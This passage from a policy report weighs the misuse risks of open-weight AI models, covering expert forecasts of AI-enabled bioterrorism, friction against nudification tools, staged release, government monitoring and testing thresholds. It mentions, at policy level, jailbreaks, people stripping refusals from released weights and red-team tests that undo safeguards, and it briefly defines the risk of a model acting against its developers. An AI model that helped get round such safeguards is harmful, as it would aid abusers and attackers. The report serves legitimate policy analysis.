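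The median expert put the chance at 0.3% with no conditions attached, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with strong mitigations. These included legally required screening of DNA orders and customers, and protection against users who try to trick models into misbehaving. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they also included keeping the leading models closed, so the 0.4% does not apply if developers release them.

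Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 had therefore risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 other experts and superforecasters at least four months later, the median was 0.3% again. This may be partly because the groups differed and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. People may also give more weight to a hypothetical breakthrough than to one that has already happened without visible consequences. Whatever the reason, the fivefold rise in the earlier study does not reliably predict how much a real test result changes opinion.

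Sixty-five of the 77 answered again after learning that AI had not produced a significant gain in the laboratory trial. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The median would have risen to 0.7% if a repeat trial had shown a fivefold gain for beginners, and to 1.3% if half of participants had succeeded.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, focuses on lone attackers and bases its estimate on past cases, expert opinion and comparable events. The full report estimates that if AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies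 about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The online abstract gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. A panel of reviewers reached similar medians, with high uncertainty.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates from a survey of 272 AI experts, who answered over three rounds in late 2025 and were shown one another's reasoning. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 was 21%, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

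| Source | Event | Chance a year | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | 1.5% | AI matches top virologists on a test |
| Forecasting Research Institute, follow-up | Same, or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% | After the laboratory trial |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 1.0% | An extra 10% of graduates can make a virus |
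| Saeri and colleagues | Any catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | About 4.6%, converted from 21% over five years | No new precautions |

The last row is not comparable with the others. Saeri and colleagues counted a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. They reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and experts rated only risks in their own fields. The experts also gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, which suggests they interpreted "catastrophe" broadly.

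The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up counts accidental releases as "human-caused", so part of its 0.2% is the risk of a laboratory leak that has nothing to do with AI. Forecasters also disagreed widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

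The forecasters' record so far gives no reason to shift all these numbers in one direction. Experts underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners at the bench. Virologists were furthest off. Their median prediction was that 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and the superforecasters' was 16%, but only 5.2% finished. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A repeat with current models would test those predictions and provide direct evidence about help, the condition on which nudification is least informative and expert opinion has changed most.

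## Should policy reduce misuse or try to prevent every case?

A government cannot choose a policy from forecasts of a few tenths of a per cent a year until it decides what its rules should achieve. Harm reduction aims for fewer victims and accepts that some misuse will continue. Under prevention, a single successful misuse means the policy has failed. People who disagree about open-weight models often have different aims in mind, and the same rule can do very well by one standard and achieve nothing by the other.

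### One control, two results

Suppose a control makes misuse inconvenient enough that 90% of casual misusers give up, but it stops none of the determined ones, who look for another way. The table uses invented numbers and counts one attempt per person.

| | Image abuse | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 950,000 | 0 |
| Determined misusers | 50,000 | 20 |
| Attempts the control prevents | 855,000 | 0 |
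| Share of attempts prevented | 85.5% | 0% |
| Attempts that remain | 145,000 | 20 |

The control also raises the share of determined abusers from 5% of the original million to 34% of the remaining 145,000. A second control that stopped 90% of the remaining casual users would prevent another 85,500 cases, a tenth as many as the first, and determined abusers would then make up 84% of those still trying. At that point the government would probably do more good by pursuing the most prolific abusers and helping victims.

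Harm reduction means that a government shouldn't reject a measure just because some abusers will get around it. The police can still investigate the remaining cases, so the policy doesn't amount to accepting them.

### The case for friction

Kamachee and colleagues defend such measures against the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that safeguarding the next video model achieves nothing because Wan and similar models are already public. They point to online piracy, where one study they cite concluded that removing links to pirated films from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, although anyone who looks hard enough can still find the films. They expect friction to be especially useful against image abuse because many perpetrators are minors.

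The piracy study is better evidence that friction works than of how well it works. An 11% to 14% rise in legal sales is far from stopping 90% of casual pirates. Also, someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no lawful substitute and may keep looking, though others may only be curious and lose interest.

Kamachee and colleagues also expect friction to keep nudification tools from becoming normal and to help the law single out people who deliberately get around safeguards. They offer no measurements of either effect. Both are plausible, and the legal one seems more dependable, because someone who has retrained a filtered model can hardly claim to have made an abusive image by accident.

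They add that early choices matter because the first widely available tools shape users' expectations. Stable Diffusion's history supports this, since the filtered version 2.0 came too late to displace version 1.x. Safeguarding a new model today would help victims mainly by keeping abuse from becoming easier or more realistic.

Developers could also release a model in stages. Kamachee and colleagues suggest starting with hosted access, then letting outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, then publishing only some of its layers, and publishing all the weights last. At each stage the developer could look for misuse and add safeguards while it still had control. This would probably reveal attempts at nudification within weeks, but it might reveal nothing about biological weapons, because so few people would try to make them. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that staged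 release is also harder for academics and small companies.

### When friction stops determined people

The example assumed that a control stops no determined misusers, which is too pessimistic. Some of the people in Binder's database abandoned their plots, so people who want such a weapon do not always keep trying. A control can also affect those who persist, by adding cost, delay or a chance of detection.

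Extra cost is a serious obstacle for a lone attacker but hardly matters to a state. Delay reduces the number of attempts. Suppose 20 groups each make one attempt a year, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten years is about 18%, but it would be about 9.5% if each attempt took two years.

Detection can be more powerful against a long project because each stage gives another chance to stop it. If a project has five stages and there is a 10% chance at each that somebody notices and intervenes, about 41% of such projects will be stopped. Making an image on a nudification website has only one stage, so the same chance of detection would stop 10% of attempts.

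Misuse can be detected only if someone is in a position to notice it. A plotter who orders DNA or rents a laboratory deals with other people, but a person running a model at home does not. Safeguards built into released weights can therefore make misuse harder and slower, but they can't help anyone detect it. Screening DNA orders can do all three.

The operator of a hosted model can also try to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company does this for Fable 5, a hosted model it released in June 2026. Anthropic does not think any developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It tries to make the most general jailbreaks very hard to find, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate the ones that succeed. A determined attacker may still get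 through, but the company can then close the account and fix the weakness.

### Open by default, with monitoring

The US government set out the best-known case for leaving weights open in July 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared restricting weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness, and it recommended monitoring. The agency found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, and too little evidence to rule them out permanently. It also thought a ban would make the missing evidence harder to collect.

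NTIA's *Recommendations* contains the detailed plan. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses if a threshold was crossed. They would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading hosted model gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it. Restrictions work best before an ability is public, so officials would have to act within that time. The responses ranged from controls on physical materials to a complete ban on distributing a model. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

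Since then, US policy has kept NTIA's support for openness but little of its monitoring. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gives the government access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. The White House then showed AI companies its framework for these reviews, which reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

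*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that draws on American press accounts, says the White House's AI review framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which developers submit voluntarily. Exempt models might be reviewed later if their abilities improve sharply.

This partly fits NTIA's plan, because the agency considered hosted models a good early indicator of what open models would soon be able to do. But testing a hosted model does not show how dangerous an open model becomes after someone removes its refusals or retrains it. The framework also leaves out Chinese models, although The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that Chinese companies now dominate open-weight AI.

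Other proposals about Chinese models have little to do with misuse. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make American companies disclose publicly when they use them. Two Republican committee chairs want to bar government agencies and contractors from using the open-weight ones, according to The Straits Times. Either measure might reduce dependence on China, but neither would stop a terrorist from using the models.

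### Release that depends on tests

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a model's openness to depend on how safe it has been shown to be. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that government AI safety institutes develop common tests and risk thresholds. Most models could still have open weights. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, researchers would have to be vetted before downloading it, much as they must apply to use UK Biobank's medical records. Other people could work with the model in a protected environment without receiving the weights.

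Özcan and colleagues object to the current system because each developer sets its own standard. They describe Anthropic flagging a potentially high weapons risk in Claude Opus 4 while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored better on general benchmarks. General benchmarks are a poor measure of weapons risk, so the models may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody outside the companies could tell whether they were.

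One careless or dishonest researcher in the vetted tier could leak the file, a weakness that medical databases share. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

A similar idea has support from people whose main aim is more openness. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes protecting the leading AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release open-weight models on a regular schedule, provided each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

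In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or hosted, before release. The tests would cover biological, cyber and alignment risks (the last being the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). He opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". A month earlier, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. Together, these positions amount to a strict threshold for release.

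His main reason is that he fears attackers will have a lasting advantage in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. If he is right, a harm-reduction policy that responds only after the first cases would be far too slow.

The same test would be harder for an open-weight model to pass. A hosted model could pass partly because its operator monitors users, while testers would have to assume that people will strip the safeguards from an open one. This difference is fair because the risks differ, but it would also favour companies that sell hosted models, including Amodei's. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep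 out competitors.

The effect of any threshold also depends on other countries, because blocking a dangerous model in one country does little good if a developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Without that cooperation, a strict American rule would delay the first dangerous release but probably not prevent it.

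### Controls outside the model

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to keep advanced AI out of the wrong hands is unrealistic and tends towards authoritarian control. She would rather strengthen society's defences during what she calls "adaptation buffers", which Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability. NTIA's policymaking runway is almost the same interval, but NTIA would use it to decide whether to restrict a model.

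An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes a related point about nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. These efforts have partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Once model weights are public, they are easy to copy and have no such bottleneck, so preventing their spread would be harder. Pathogens fall somewhere in between, because making one requires physical materials, but far less conspicuous ones than uranium.

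Physical controls have a practical advantage over rules on models. A company that screens a DNA order can stop it whether the customer used an open-weight model, a hosted one or a textbook. But these controls have to be in place in time. The new American screening policy will take almost a year to come fully into effect, while open-weight models trail hosted ones by only a few months.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a complement to changing what models can do. That seems right, because a short delay in releasing a dangerous model helps much more if somebody uses the time to finish a defence.

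### What strict rules cost

Outside researchers have learned much of what they know about safeguards from models with open weights. The studies that retrained Evo 2, for example, needed its weights. NTIA says open weights also make it easier for independent auditors to check a developer's claims and help academics without their own models to study safety. A vetted-access scheme would preserve some of this work, but it would be more likely to refuse a student or a researcher in a poorer country.

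Organisations that run open models on their own machines to protect sensitive data would also have to trust the operator of a hosted model with that data. Anthropic's 30-day data retention is a sensible precaution against jailbreaks, but it reduces privacy for every honest customer.

The strongest industry case against restriction is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter whose 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. It was published after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models at a much lower cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories accept that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single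 points of failure, since outsiders may not notice when such a model goes wrong. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further and argues that government restriction is currently a greater risk than the models' security problems.

Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to hosted ones. This is a reason to check their claims, but not to dismiss them, because Nvidia's worry about concentration and Anthropic's worry about biological misuse can be sound whatever the companies' motives.

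The size of the economic loss is unclear. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% to national income, but they found little evidence on open-weight models specifically. A strict threshold would affect only the most capable models, so startups could keep using the rest.

Any test produces false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags nine of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. It would hold back about 50 harmless models to stop nine dangerous ones, and one dangerous model would still get through. Someone who cared only about prevention would want a more sensitive test, which would usually hold back more harmless models.

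Something like a false alarm may already have happened with hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic said officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

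That is the company's account, and the company says the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the concern was. The government lifted the restrictions in time for Anthropic to begin restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Customers had been without both models for nearly three weeks.

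A mistaken restriction does harm but can be lifted, whereas nobody can reverse a mistaken release. This is a good reason for caution about a model that might help novices make a pathogen, but a poor reason to hold back ordinary models, because the delay would deprive many people of something useful and prevent very little harm.

Capability thresholds designed for catastrophes would also do little for victims of nudification. NTIA noted that many image and video generators are small, and that a personal computer is enough to make a deepfake. Image abuse needs its own measures, such as filtering training data and removing abusive models from platforms. Kamachee and colleagues think these measures could substantially reduce the abuse without a ban on powerful open-weight models.

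### What would count as success?

A government that wants to reduce image abuse can check whether the number of victims falls. It could survey the same kinds of people every year, including school pupils, and ask whether anyone has made nudified images of them. Comparing places that adopted a rule with places that did not would help separate the rule's effect from other changes.

Website traffic is easier to measure but can be misleading. Visits might fall because people moved to chat bots or started running models at home. The visitors who left might also have been the least likely to make an image. A single measurement soon after the rule took effect could overstate its lasting effect, as it would have for the seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites, whose effect faded within about six weeks.

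The catastrophes a policy prevents cannot be counted. Suppose a policy halves the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 0.15%. The chance of a century without one is 74% without the policy and 86% with it, so even a century without an epidemic would be only weak evidence that the policy had worked. Yet if such an epidemic killed a million people, the policy would save an average of 1,500 lives a year, though nobody could identify the people saved.

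One attack would not prove that a policy had failed. A policy that cut the risk of an attack over some period from 20% to 10% would be a great success, but an attack would still happen one time in ten. Treating a single attack as failure is useful when a government decides how cautious to be, but a poor way to judge the decision afterwards.

Officials therefore have to test the parts of the system separately. They can send disguised test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many the suppliers refuse, or pay experts to undo a model's safeguards and see how long it takes. They can repeat the laboratory trial with beginners and measure how quickly hospitals install security updates. These tests show whether a control works against the testers, but a real attacker may be more patient or may choose a supplier that nobody tested.

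Reports of near misses are harder to interpret. An increase could mean that more people are attempting misuse, or that suppliers and developers have become better at noticing attempts. The reports are most useful when investigators establish how far each person got and what stopped them.

NTIA's plan to set indicators and thresholds in advance would help with either aim, because officials could not redefine success after seeing the results. A government that restricts a class of models should also say in advance which test results would persuade it to lift the restriction, since people could cite years without an attack as evidence either that the rule is working or that it was never needed.
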